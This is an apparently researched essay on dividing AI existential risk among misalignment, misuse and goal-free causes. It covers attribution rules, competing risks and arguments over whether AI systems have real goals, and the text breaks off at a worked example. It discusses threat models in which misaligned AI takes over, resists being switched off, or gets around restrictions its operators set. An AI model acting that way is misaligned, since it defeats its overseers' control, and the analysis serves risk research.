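Several of the tournament's teams argued that an AI catastrophe would not be so much more likely than other catastrophes to kill everyone, because killing everyone is very hard. Millions of people live in remote places, the logistics would be daunting, and people would defend themselves. These obstacles would stop most disasters short of extinction. A virus has no goal of reaching the islands it missed, and a nuclear war ends when the weapons run out or the commanders stop.

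An adversary that adapts can try again. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity lives in 50 isolated communities, and that a pandemic has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all 50 is about 0.5%. Now suppose that an adversary has the same 90% chance of destroying a community with each attack, but can find the survivors and attack up to three times. Each community then has a 99.9% chance of being destroyed, and the chance that all 50 are destroyed is about 95%.

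On average, the pandemic destroys 45 communities and the adversary destroys almost exactly 50. A forecaster asked only whether more than 10% of humanity would die would give nearly the same answer for both. The ability to adapt has little effect on the chance of passing that threshold, but the chance of extinction depends almost entirely on it.

The example assumes that each community's fate is independent and that nobody stops the adversary between attacks. A hazard that reached everyone in the same way could cause extinction without adapting. Some teams suggested that AI systems might make Earth uninhabitable for people by altering the environment for their own purposes, for instance by lowering temperatures. This would be a group A scenario if the systems were pursuing an objective their operators didn't intend, even though nobody was targeting survivors.

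It also partly answers another objection from the tournament, that AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill people in remote places. Survivors might die as a side effect. An existential catastrophe also wouldn't require killing them, because humanity would already have lost its future if only a few scattered groups remained with no means of regaining control.

Learning from experience makes the difference larger. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters doubted that an AI catastrophe would reach 10% of humanity, because smaller disasters would prompt protective rules first. This is a good argument about failing power grids, because engineers learn from each blackout what to fix. It is weaker for an opponent that can study the new rules for ways around them, or avoid causing a warning event until it is ready.

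An adaptive adversary doesn't have to be a misaligned AI. A group of people with obedient AI agents could also return to kill the survivors, and that would be a group B catastrophe. The main reason to expect fewer of these is that hardly anyone wants to kill all of humanity, themselves included. A terrorist may want mass death and a government may want victory, but neither normally gains from extinction. An AI system with a conflicting goal might not depend on human survivors in the same way. Counting only extinction therefore raises group A's share of the risk relative to group B's because of what people usually want, not because obedient AI would be less capable.

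### Permanent harm without extinction

That argument is much weaker when the outcome is existential catastrophe in the wider sense. A war or a pandemic might leave hundreds of millions alive in a civilisation that never recovers, and a dictatorship might last indefinitely without killing many people. Chin mentions a distinction in the literature between decisive existential risks, in which one overwhelming event does the damage, and accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until recovery becomes impossible. Repeated cyberattacks, a damaged economy and a breakdown of trust could together have that result, though none of them would be an existential catastrophe alone.

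Toby Ord rates engineered pathogens as much more dangerous relative to AI than the superforecasters did. Hadshar lists Ord's probability of existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens as 3.3% over roughly a century, a third of his 10% for AI. The superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens was about a fortieth of their median for AI. Ord's outcome also includes a collapse without recovery, so some difference is to be expected. But his 0.1% for nuclear weapons is close to the superforecasters' 0.074%, so the broader definition probably explains only a small part of the gap for pathogens. The rest would be disagreement about how dangerous pathogens are. Ord's 3.3% also includes pandemics that people could engineer without AI, which wouldn't count towards AI risk.

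Lock-in, in which a regime or a set of values becomes impossible to change, is a stronger case for group B. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. If one in 50 of those futures led to permanent authoritarian rule over the whole world, that would be a 0.5% risk of existential catastrophe, more than the tournament's superforecasters gave to extinction from AI. The one in 50 is invented, and the two forecasts come from different people with different assumptions. But the comparison shows that even a small chance of authoritarian rule becoming global and permanent could make lock-in matter as much as extinction.

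The Delphi experts also thought pragmatic precautions would reduce the chance of a catastrophic outcome less for power centralisation (by about two-fifths) than for misalignment (by nearly half). One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their advantage self-reinforcing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives authoritarian lock-in as an example of a catastrophic harm, on the same level as a million deaths, but acknowledges that more than 100 million deaths might be a closer equivalent.

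These three kinds of harm could become permanent in different ways. After a war or a pandemic, there may be nobody trying to stop the survivors from rebuilding, so the harm is permanent only if the damage is great enough to prevent recovery on its own. A regime with AI police and an AI army can keep suppressing attempts to remove it. It adapts to opposition, as misaligned AI would, but its goals come from people.

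Anyone who counts only extinction therefore has good reason to put most of the AI risk in group A. Including permanent tyranny raises group B's share. The size of the increase depends mainly on how likely lasting lock-in is, and none of these surveys gives a figure for that.

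## Handling scenarios that have more than one cause

Suppose a criminal gang steals an AI model from the company that trained it and uses it to extort money from hospitals. The model has a conflicting goal, which the company's safeguards had kept in check. The gang's computers have no such safeguards, and the model takes control of far more than hospital networks, causing an existential catastrophe. This would not have happened without the theft, because the safeguards would have held, or without the conflicting goal, because the gang would only have committed a serious crime. Anyone dividing the risk between misalignment and misuse has to decide where to count this scenario.

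### Three ways to count the same ten futures

Take 100 equally likely futures, of which 10 end in catastrophe:

- 4 need misaligned goals but no misuse.
- 3 need misuse but no misaligned goals.
- 3 need both, like the theft.

The shares depend on the rule for the three futures that need both.

| Rule | Misalignment | Misuse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cause: count a future only if it needs nothing else on the list | 40% | 30% | 70% |
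| Necessary condition: count every future that would not happen without the cause | 70% | 60% | 130% |
| Equal division: split each shared future evenly | 55% | 45% | 100% |

When an outcome needs several things at once, the shares of responsibility assigned to them can add up to more than 100%, so a sum of 130% is not an error. *The causal pie model* uses an example from the epidemiologist Rothman, in which a lamp shines because it has a bulb, a wire, a switch in the right position, a power grid and a power source. If any one of these is missing, the lamp goes dark, so each is 100% responsible for the light, and together they are 500% responsible.

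The necessary-condition share is much like the attributable fraction used in epidemiology. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) defines that fraction as the difference between the average risk in a population and the risk among people without the exposure, divided by the average risk. Levine notes that the fractions for different causes of a disease usually add up to more than 100%, because a heart attack attributable to high blood pressure is often attributable to high cholesterol too.

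Only the necessary-condition share shows how much risk would remain without misaligned goals. Removing those goals prevents 7 of the 10 catastrophes, so a 10% risk falls to 3%. Using the only-cause share of 40% would give a remaining risk of 6%, which wrongly assumes that the three thefts would end in catastrophe even if the model had no conflicting goal. Equal division would give 4.5%, which isn't the risk in any version of this example.

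The other two rules are useful for different questions. The only-cause share for misalignment shows how many catastrophes would still happen if people prevented all misuse. Equal division is useful for distributing a fixed amount of credit, blame or money. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) applies it to cancer patients exposed to both tobacco smoke and asbestos. An exposure gets all the responsibility if it was the only active cause, and half if both were active.

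*Shapley values* (2019) gives an example of what can go wrong without such a rule. Two donors can fund either a joint project that needs them both and produces 15 units of benefit, or two separate projects that produce 10 units each. If each donor counts all the benefit that would not have happened without their gift, each claims 15 units for the joint project and prefers it, although the separate projects produce 20 in total. If they divide the credit equally, each gets 7.5 units for the joint project, so the separate projects look better. Similarly, if there were 10 catastrophes to prevent, a team that eliminated misalignment could claim to have prevented 7 and a team that eliminated misuse could claim 6, for a total of 13.

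Equal division is also what we get by removing the causes one at a time and averaging over the possible orders. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, describe this method for diseases with many risk factors. In the example there are two orders:

- If misaligned goals go first, their removal prevents 7 catastrophes, and removing misuse then prevents the other 3.
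- If misuse goes first, its removal prevents 6, and removing misaligned goals then prevents the other 4.

Averaged over the two orders, misalignment accounts for (7 + 4) / 2 = 5.5 catastrophes and misuse for (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5. Each order accounts for all 10 catastrophes. The number of orders grows very fast with more causes. Ferguson and his co-authors worked with ten risk factors for stroke, which can go in about 3.6 million orders, so they averaged over a random sample of orders.

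The test for groups A, B and C always replaces a misaligned system first and takes away the ability to pursue goals second, so the theft goes into group A. This fixed order lets the three groups add up to 100% while group A's share is still a necessary-condition share. But it also makes groups B and C understate the importance of misuse, because they contain only 3 of the 6 catastrophes that people could prevent by stopping misuse.

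People who estimate the risk can avoid choosing a rule by reporting the overlap separately. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this for diseases, giving each combination of causes its own share so that the total is exactly 100%. Here the shares would be 40% for misalignment alone, 30% for misuse alone and 30% for both, and a reader could work out every number in the table from them. A published division of 55% and 45% isn't enough to recover these shares, because it would also fit a world with no overlap, or one in which 90% of catastrophes need both causes and the other 10% need only misalignment. Removing misaligned goals would leave 45% of the risk in the first world and none in the second.

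### Removing a cause is different from finding it absent

A survey could try to measure the necessary-condition share by asking how likely catastrophe is if AI turns out to be aligned. But that question covers only the futures in which AI is aligned anyway, and those might be safer for other reasons.

Suppose 40 of the 100 futures contain AI with conflicting goals, and 2 of the 3 catastrophes that need only misuse fall among those 40, because careless governments allow both misalignment and misuse. The other 60 futures then contain one catastrophe, a risk of 1.7%. With that figure, Levine's formula gives misalignment a share of 83%. But if someone removed the conflicting goals from all 100 futures, 3 catastrophes would remain, and the share would still be 70%.

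Ferguson and colleagues criticise definitions that ignore this difference. They say such a definition, taken literally, could attribute heart disease to doctor visits, since people who never see a doctor have less heart disease. Their own definition compares the actual world with one in which the risk factor was always absent.

The share of risk attributed to a cause also depends on how broadly the forecaster defines that cause. Levine points out that if we counted being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer, its attributable fraction could be 100%, and we would have learned nothing about the disease. Likewise, if "misalignment" includes every case in which an AI system does something nobody wanted, it includes failed sensors and wrong answers, and its share rises even though nobody has found a new danger from conflicting goals.

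Levine doubts that it makes sense to divide up causation when several causes act together. She thinks an attributable fraction is useful only if we can name an intervention that would remove the excess risk and change nothing else. Her objection is serious for anyone who wants to rank research programmes by their share of the risk. It is weaker when we ask how much risk would remain without misaligned goals, because that question specifies what to remove. But the answer can still depend on how the goals are removed, which the question leaves open.

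### Competing risks

Removing a necessary cause would prevent each catastrophe discussed so far, but sometimes another catastrophe would take its place. For example, a misaligned AI that seizes control in 2040 prevents a nuclear war that people would otherwise have fought in 2045. Statisticians call these competing risks, because whichever happens first stops us from observing the other.

Suppose AI takeover has a 30% chance, and other AI catastrophes have a 20% chance if there is no takeover. Out of 100 futures, 30 end in takeover and 14 of the remaining 70 end in another catastrophe, so the total risk is 44%.

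Preventing the 30 takeovers would reduce the 44 catastrophes by fewer than 30, because the futures that would have ended in takeover would still face the other dangers. If 20% of those 30 futures end badly, that adds 6 catastrophes to the 14 that didn't involve takeover, and the remaining risk is 20%.

So takeover is the actual cause of 30 in 44 catastrophes, or 68%, but its necessary-condition share is only 24 in 44, or 55%. The necessary-condition share for the other catastrophes is 14 in 44, or 32%, because removing them would leave the 30 takeovers. The two necessary-condition shares add up to about 86% rather than 100% because 6 of the 44 futures end in catastrophe whichever danger we remove.

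The 20% depends on three assumptions:

- Both figures refer to the same outcome, period and conditions.
- The 30 futures saved from takeover are as dangerous in other ways as the 70 that never had one.
- Whatever prevents the takeovers doesn't change the other risks.

*Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* (Greenland, 2005) explains why the second assumption often fails in medicine. If a new treatment cures a heavy smoker of lung cancer, it could be a mistake to predict his remaining years from those of heavy smokers who never had the disease. Those smokers may be more resistant to other cancers as well, perhaps because their cells repair DNA better. Similarly, futures headed for takeover may have weaknesses that make other catastrophes more likely, such as reckless companies or governments that react slowly. If half of the 30 would end in another catastrophe instead, the remaining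 risk is 29%. It could be as low as 14% if none of them would, or as high as 44% if all of them would.

Whether the third assumption holds depends on how the cause is removed. Greenland imagines a smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54. He would have escaped that death if he had never smoked or if chemotherapy had cured the tumour. If he had never smoked, he would probably have avoided heart disease too and might have lived for decades. If chemotherapy had cured him, a heart attack might have killed him soon afterwards.

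Removing misaligned goals through better alignment could raise the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques and foreseeable improvements plausibly do this, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a terrorist wants. If preventing takeover this way raised the risk of misuse from 20% to 25%, a 25% risk would remain. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

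*Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* warns that imagining a world without competing events is often impossible or scientifically uninformative. A forecaster of AI risk can at least state the imagined change precisely, as in step 2 of the sorting test, but the resulting estimate is still a judgment about a world nobody can observe.

The correction matters little when the risks are small. The gap between subtraction and the corrected figure is the product of the two probabilities, here 30% × 20% = 6 percentage points. With a 3% chance of takeover and 2% for everything else, the gap would be 0.06 points. But the gap is large enough to matter for Christiano's figures, which are 22% for takeover and 24% for other ways of irreversibly damaging the future. His 24 points fall within the 78 futures in 100 that have no takeover, so the risk in those futures is about 31%. If the other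 22 would be equally dangerous without takeover, removing it lowers his total from 46% to 31%, and takeover's necessary-condition share is 33% instead of 48%. This counts against treating 48% as close to a minimum, despite the earlier reasons for doing so.

### Existential outcomes without a catastrophe

Another way to lose part of the risk is to begin with forecasts of large disasters and ask how many would become permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the probabilities in a way that shows what such a calculation omits. They separate existential outcomes in futures with a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI from existential outcomes in futures without one:

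P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

E is any of their three existential outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment), C is the civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if that catastrophe happens. The formula follows from the rules of probability and doesn't assume the causes are independent. Their paper gives no estimates for the terms, so the following numbers are invented.

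Out of 100 futures, 20 contain a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Humanity avoids a permanent loss in 15 of those 20, so Q is 75%, and the other 5 are existential catastrophes. Of the 80 futures without a civilisation-scale catastrophe, 4 end with people permanently losing control of their future as decisions gradually pass to machines. The total existential risk is 20% × 25% + 4% = 9%.

A forecaster who considers only catastrophes gets 5%. This figure omits the gradual futures, because they contain no disaster to count in P(C). Even a perfect estimate of Q wouldn't include them, since Q describes only what happens after a disaster. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, leaving out the last term amounts to assuming that its probability is zero. Anyone who multiplies a survey's forecast of mass death by the chance that mass death becomes permanent makes this assumption, perhaps without noticing.

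Leaving out the gradual futures changes each group's share as well as the total. If 3 of the 5 existential catastrophes belong to group A, its share appears to be 60%. Adding the 4 gradual futures lowers that share to 3 in 9, or 33%, if they belong to group B, but raises it to 7 in 9, or 78%, if they belong to group A. People disagree about how to sort gradual disempowerment, and a forecast based only on catastrophes would not show how much the shares depend on that choice.

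The two terms don't correspond to causes. A misaligned AI could take control without any large disaster, and that future would count in the second term along with gradual disempowerment. A future counts in the first term if it contains both a catastrophe and a permanent loss, whether or not the catastrophe caused the loss. Claiming that it did requires an explanation of how.

Q, the chance that a catastrophe is permanent, can also rise while the world gets safer. Suppose better emergency planning prevents 10 of the 15 recoverable catastrophes and 1 of the 5 permanent ones. Four of the remaining 9 are permanent, so Q rises from 25% to 44%, even though the existential risk that comes with catastrophes falls from 5% to 4%.

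### Signs of a faulty division

Four mistakes are common enough to check for in any published breakdown of AI risk.

- *Someone has added up shares from overlapping categories.* The risks in the Delphi study overlap in this way. Rescaling the shares until they add up to 100% doesn't help. The necessary-condition shares of 70% and 60% would become 54% and 46%, which suggests that 4.6 of the 10 catastrophes would remain without misaligned goals, when the true number is 3.
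- *The author treats a "primary cause" as a necessary one.* If everyone blames the gang for the three thefts, misalignment is the primary cause of 4 catastrophes in 10, although removing it would prevent 7. Chin allows the source of a risk to be humans, AI or a combination of the two, and a survey that offered the third option would reveal some of the overlap.
- *Nobody has examined "other".* Respondents who choose it, as many did in the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers, should say whether their scenario would still happen if the AI had no conflicting goal. A breakdown with no "other" category may be worse, since it implies that the list of causes is complete.
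- *The outcome changes between the part and the total.* In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI was a quarter of their median for a global catastrophe from AI. If a reader took the extinction figure as an estimate for misaligned AI, because extinction sounds like the work of a hostile machine, that quarter would look like misalignment's share of the risk.

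## Deciding which form of deflationism is assumed

We can ask how much risk would remain if AI had no misaligned goals without specifying why it would have none. Engineers might succeed in building AI without them. Deflationists instead claim that AI systems never have real goals. Whether this should lower a risk estimate depends on what the deflationist means, because people use the same words to make three different claims.

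Take an AI agent that runs a warehouse. The staff say it wants to keep the shelves full. Someone who objects to "wants" could be making any of these claims:

- *Metaphysical*: the agent has no real goals, whatever it does. It might keep the shelves full for years, through strikes and floods, without wanting anything.
- *Explanatory*: describing the agent as having a goal doesn't predict its behaviour better than other descriptions. "It reorders any item when fewer than 20 are left" might do just as well.
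- *Behavioural*: the agent won't steer reliably towards full shelves over long tasks and changing conditions. If its main supplier goes bankrupt, the shelves will empty.

People can easily argue for one form of deflationism and then draw the conclusions of another. For example, someone who hears that language models only predict words may accept the metaphysical claim, then lower their estimate of the risk as if they had learned that the agent will fail.

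### The metaphysical claim

The best argument for the metaphysical claim starts from how language models work. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a model as a system that computes which words are likely to come next, based on the human writing it was trained on. That writing is full of people who want things, so the model can continue a conversation as such a person would. Shanahan and his co-authors call this role-play, and they say it is "role-play all the way down" because they don't think a hidden actor with its own agenda is playing the parts.

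They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot answers consistently and finally names an object that fits its answers. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it never chose one. Similarly, a chatbot could appear to have a goal because at each point it produces what someone with that goal would say, though it has no goal of its own.

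The example fits a bare chatbot better than an agent with a memory. Shanahan and colleagues note that the chatbot could easily write down an object in a monologue hidden from the user. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents that combine a language model with a written record of their observations and plans. These agents consult their goals when deciding what to pay attention to, and one started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. An agent like this does commit to something, though a deflationist can reply that a sentence in a file is not a desire.

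The best objection is that explaining a system's behaviour as word prediction may not rule out explaining it by desire. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that we can explain human behaviour in terms of nerve cells without concluding that people want nothing. A deflationist has to draw that conclusion about people too, or explain why the argument works only for machines. A system trained to predict words can also learn other skills that help it predict. For example, being able to reason helps it continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is".

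The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way of predicting behaviour, the *intentional stance*, in which we treat a system as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* quotes his view that any system we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". If he is right, the metaphysical claim can't be true unless the explanatory claim is too, so the deflationist has to reject his view. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes a passage in which the philosopher David Chalmers says that most philosophers do reject it.

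People who accept Dennett's approach can still agree with much of the role-play account. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the character in a conversation plausibly has a mind, because its psychological patterns let us predict what it will do, but that the model generating the character does not.

Observing behaviour can't establish the metaphysical claim, since the claim is compatible with any behaviour. We would need to agree on what a desire requires, and then find evidence that AI systems lack it. Possible requirements include consciousness, a body and the right kind of history, but cognitive scientists disagree about whether a mind needs them. Even proof that AI isn't conscious might not be enough. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish consciousness, which requires a lot of a system, from belief and desire, which on some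 accounts require much less. On one such account, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a desire is an internal state that represents an outcome and has the right effects on behaviour.

If Fodor's account is correct, researchers could look for desires inside a model. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* doubts that tools for inspecting a model's internals are enough alone to identify desires. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suspects that the dispute is partly verbal, because "belief" and "desire" each have several meanings and a system could meet the conditions for one meaning but not another.

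The metaphysical claim doesn't rule out any of the three groups of scenarios, because the sorting test depends only on whether a system behaves as though it has a goal. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes such behaviour in terms of *quasi-desires*. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as desiring something, whether or not it really does. He admits that this condition is easy to meet, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-desires.

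An as-if goal requires more than a quasi-desire, because it has to last. We can interpret a chatbot as wanting to help in one reply and wanting to insult us in the next, but quasi-desires that change this quickly don't reliably steer its behavior.

### The explanatory claim

The best argument for the explanatory claim is that goals may be a poor guide to what a language model will do. Congdon points out that if a user tells a model to play a villain, the beliefs and desires it seems to have reverse immediately, and he thinks this limits the use of describing it in those terms. The prompt would be a better basis for predicting the next reply. It is also easy to attribute a goal after the fact. If the warehouse agent lets the shelves run empty, someone can always say that it wanted to save money.

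The best objection is that the usual alternatives predict even less. "It's only predicting the next word" is true of a language model whatever it writes. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to explaining everything people do as matter in motion, which can account for any action afterwards but can't predict which action someone will take. By contrast, if a model passes a test about another person's false belief, and we conclude that it can represent other people's beliefs, we can predict that it will pass different tests of the same ability. That prediction is informative because it could turn out to be wrong.

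*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) similarly argues that when a model's words refer to something new, beliefs, desires and intentions explain this more easily than the details of the software do.

Chalmers accepts that we can often predict a system's actions better from its algorithms than by attributing goals to it. He thinks we still need something like goals to understand why a system acts and to see what different actions have in common. In his example, researchers find the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a model, which could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if they find a whole thought, such as "a war will break out", they need to know whether the system expects the war or is trying to cause it.

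### Measuring goal-directedness

Evidence about the explanatory claim has to show how well goals predict behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formal measure of this. In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid and cheese appears to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

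1. Choose a possible goal, here getting the cheese.
2. Work out how a mouse would behave at each level of success at getting the cheese, with its choices otherwise as random as possible. This gives a range of model mice, each with its own fixed chance of moving towards the cheese.
3. Find the model that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is the one that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.
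4. Compare its predictions with those of a fair coin.

The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best model gave to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same figure for the coin:

0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) − ln(0.5) = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options. This is the natural logarithm of 2, because the goal predicts each move with certainty, while a coin flip would give it a probability of one half. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its moves are just as systematic. A system that can't affect an outcome always scores 0 for that outcome.

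The maximum score rises with the number of decisions. Over ten such choices, the 80% mouse would score 1.9, more than a perfect mouse scores on one. So a system that scores high on a long task doesn't necessarily pursue its goal more reliably than one that scores lower on a short task.

When nobody knows which goal to test, MacDermott and colleagues search a set of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. They suggest that this could help with a recommendation system suspected of trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. So far they have tried their methods only in small experiments.

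A high score would show that the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour better than chance, but to test the explanatory claim we have to compare the goal with other descriptions. "It turns towards the smell" predicts the behaviour exactly as well as "it is trying to get the cheese". We could distinguish the two by adding a barrier, so that the only route to the cheese begins with a step away from it. A capable mouse would take the detour if it were trying to get the cheese, but would push against the barrier if it were only turning towards the smell.

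The same experiment would work in the warehouse. If the main supplier goes bankrupt, an agent with the goal of full shelves should look for another, while an agent following the reordering rule should keep sending orders to the old one. The explanatory claim would gain strong support if a simple rule, chosen without using changes like this, predicted the agent's behavior across many of them as well as a goal did. If the goal kept predicting successful workarounds that the rules missed, the claim would be false for that agent.

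### Why the effect depends on what replaces goal talk

Someone who accepts the explanatory claim still needs a way to predict what AI systems will do. If a company decides to switch off an agent halfway through a long task, for example, the alternatives to goal talk lead to different predictions about what the agent will do.

| Description used instead of goals | What it predicts about the shutdown | Effect on the groups |
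|---|---|---|
| The system multiplies matrices, or predicts the next word | Nothing in particular | None, but one reason to expect group A scenarios is gone |
| The system plays a character | Whatever the character would do | Depends on the character |
| The system predicts events and steers them | The same as goal talk | None |
| The system repeats familiar patterns and fails when conditions change | Little effective resistance to an unfamiliar method | Removes most of A and part of B |

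An agent described as matrix multiplication may still resist being switched off. But the description rules out arguing that it would resist because staying switched on helps with almost any objective, since that argument assumes the agent has an objective. The description gives no reason to expect cooperation either. A forecaster who adopts it should become less certain about group A and rely more on tests of what systems do.

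An AI that is only playing a character could cause the same disaster as one with goals of its own. If it seized a power station, people would still lose control of the station. Shanahan and colleagues note that science fiction often features an AI that attacks people to protect itself, so a model can play that part if something in the conversation prompts it. They add that when an agent can send emails or use other tools, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character that does "starts to look a little moot".

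The two descriptions do differ on when we should expect trouble. We should worry most about an agent with a goal when resistance would help it achieve that goal, but about an agent playing a part when its situation resembles a story in which machines rebel, even if rebellion would achieve nothing. Accepting role-play could therefore raise or lower an estimate for group A, depending on how often agents meet situations that resemble those stories.

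Congdon suggests replacing "believe" and "desire" with "predict" and "steer", words he takes from Yudkowsky and Soares. This avoids implying that AI has a human psychology, but it doesn't lower the estimated risk, because a system that steers towards the wrong outcome is what group A requires. To remove many scenarios, a description must predict that the system will fail under new conditions, and anyone who adopts such a description has in effect accepted the behavioural claim.

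### The behavioural claim

The best argument for the behavioural claim is that a system that seemed to understand a problem can fail when the problem is changed slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon then refuses to operate on his son, saying "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models kept giving this answer even in a version where the mother died instead.

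A long real-world task involves many such changes, and mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time but a 500-step task only 0.7% of the time.

The best objection is that a failure doesn't always mean an ability is missing. Models have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", but they process text in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the problem is closer to poor eyesight than to an inability to count. People make similar slips. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though the Ark was Noah's.

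The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects the mistakes. If the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of them before they do any damage, the chance of completing 500 steps rises from 0.7% to 61%. Better checking could therefore make long tasks feasible even if the agent made just as many mistakes.

Researchers could test the behavioural claim by giving agents long tasks and changing the conditions halfway through, by removing a tool, adding an opponent or inserting a misleading instruction. If their success rate fell close to zero as tasks got longer, whatever checks and written memory they had, that would support the claim for those agents. But many risk estimates run to 2100, so a deflationist also needs a reason to think later systems will have the same weakness.

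These tests are not about minds, so many people would call the behavioural claim a forecast about capability. Someone who believes that AI systems have real desires could still expect them to be too disorganised to take over the world.

If the behavioural claim is true, it rules out most group A scenarios. Taking control from people who are fighting back would probably need long and adaptable plans, which is why Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous system includes agentic planning. Some scenarios remain because they need only a short period of steering. For example, a system that already controls missiles could do enormous damage by pursuing the wrong target for ten minutes.

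Part of group B no longer counts either. A cult that relies on an agent to run a weapons programme for months will probably fail, but a regime might still use obedient AI police if human officers corrected them every hour. Group C doesn't change.

In 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope their operators had authorised, which bears mainly on the behavioural claim. An agent that gets around a restriction and continues is steering under changing conditions, so it is evidence against any version of the claim that says AI systems can't do this. It is weaker evidence against the version that matters most for existential risk, because getting past one barrier is much easier than overcoming determined opposition for months or years. An agent that exceeded its scope because of a misread instruction or a software error would be weaker evidence still.

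The same behaviour is relevant to the explanatory claim only if describing the agents as having goals would have predicted their next actions better than describing them as role-playing or making a simple error. Investigators could test this by writing down what each description predicts before they read the rest of an agent's records. The behaviour isn't evidence against the metaphysical claim, which is compatible with an agent getting around every restriction its operators impose.

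### Whether only real desires stay stable under pressure

A deflationist can still argue that real goals matter to the risk, because only real desires would persist under pressure. A starving man keeps looking for food even if someone orders him to stop, but an actor playing a starving man walks off the stage when the theatre catches fire. If AI systems only play parts, an interruption or a clever argument should be enough to make them stop. The metaphysical claim that they lack real goals would then support the behavioural claim that they give up under pressure, and would be a reason to lower the estimate.

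But the actor leaves when there is a fire because he has a real desire to stay alive, which matters more to him than the play. If a language model does nothing but role-play, it has no such desire to make it stop. It might stay in character where the actor would leave, or switch to another part when the conversation changes, and the comparison gives no reason to expect the new part to be harmless.

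Simpler cases also show that stability and desire can each occur without the other. A thermostat brings a room back to the same temperature every time someone opens a window, and hardly anyone thinks it wants to. People can give up their diets even though they really want to lose weight. The deflationist can reply that a thermostat's task is simple, and that staying on course in a complicated world takes a real desire. That could be true, but it needs separate evidence. A written plan that an agent rereads, training that rewards it for finishing tasks, and regular checks for mistakes could all keep it on course, and none of them obviously requires a mind.

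Some people might define a real desire as one that stays stable under pressure. They would then have to show that AI systems are unstable before concluding that AI has no real desires. The evidence of instability would already support the behavioural claim directly, so the argument from desire to stability would add nothing.

The reply is strongest when one fact supports both claims. Suppose AI systems lack real desires because nothing inside them lasts from one moment to the next. The same fact could make them lose track of long tasks, which would be a good reason to lower an estimate for group A. But a forecaster could lower it for that reason without deciding whether lasting states would amount to desires. If engineers gave the systems a reliable memory, the reason for lowering the estimate would disappear, even if philosophers still agreed that the systems wanted nothing.

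Instability can also be dangerous. If one prompt can turn a system from a villain into a helpful assistant, another prompt can turn it back. Such unstable systems are less likely to complete a takeover that takes years, but they are also harder to trust with tasks where serious harm can happen within hours.

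## Recalculating the estimate on the assumption that deflationism is true

Each form of deflationism predicts something different about AI systems, so each calls for a different correction to a risk estimate. Once we know the shares of groups A, B and C, the correction is simple arithmetic:

R′ = R × (s_A × f_A + s_B × f_B + s_C × f_C)

- R is the forecaster's current estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, for a stated outcome, period and set of conditions.
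- R′ is the estimate the forecaster should hold if a particular form of deflationism is true.
- s_A, s_B and s_C are the shares of R that belong to the misaligned-goal scenarios (A), the human-directed agent scenarios (B) and the goal-free scenarios (C). They add up to 1.
- f_A, f_B and f_C are the factors by which deflationism changes each group's probability. A factor of 1 leaves the group as it was, 0.5 halves it and 0 removes it.

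The formula works only if every catastrophic future belongs to exactly one group, but the causes behind the groups can interact, as with the two branches of Sienicki and Sienicki's formula. For example, if competition leads a company to release a system with a conflicting goal, any effect of deflationism on that future should be counted in f_A.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster puts the total risk at 10% and attributes 50% of it to group A, 20% to group B and 30% to group C. The groups therefore contribute 5, 2 and 3 percentage points.

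*If the metaphysical claim is true*, AI systems have no real goals but behave exactly as the forecaster expected, so all three factors are 1 and the estimate stays at 10%.

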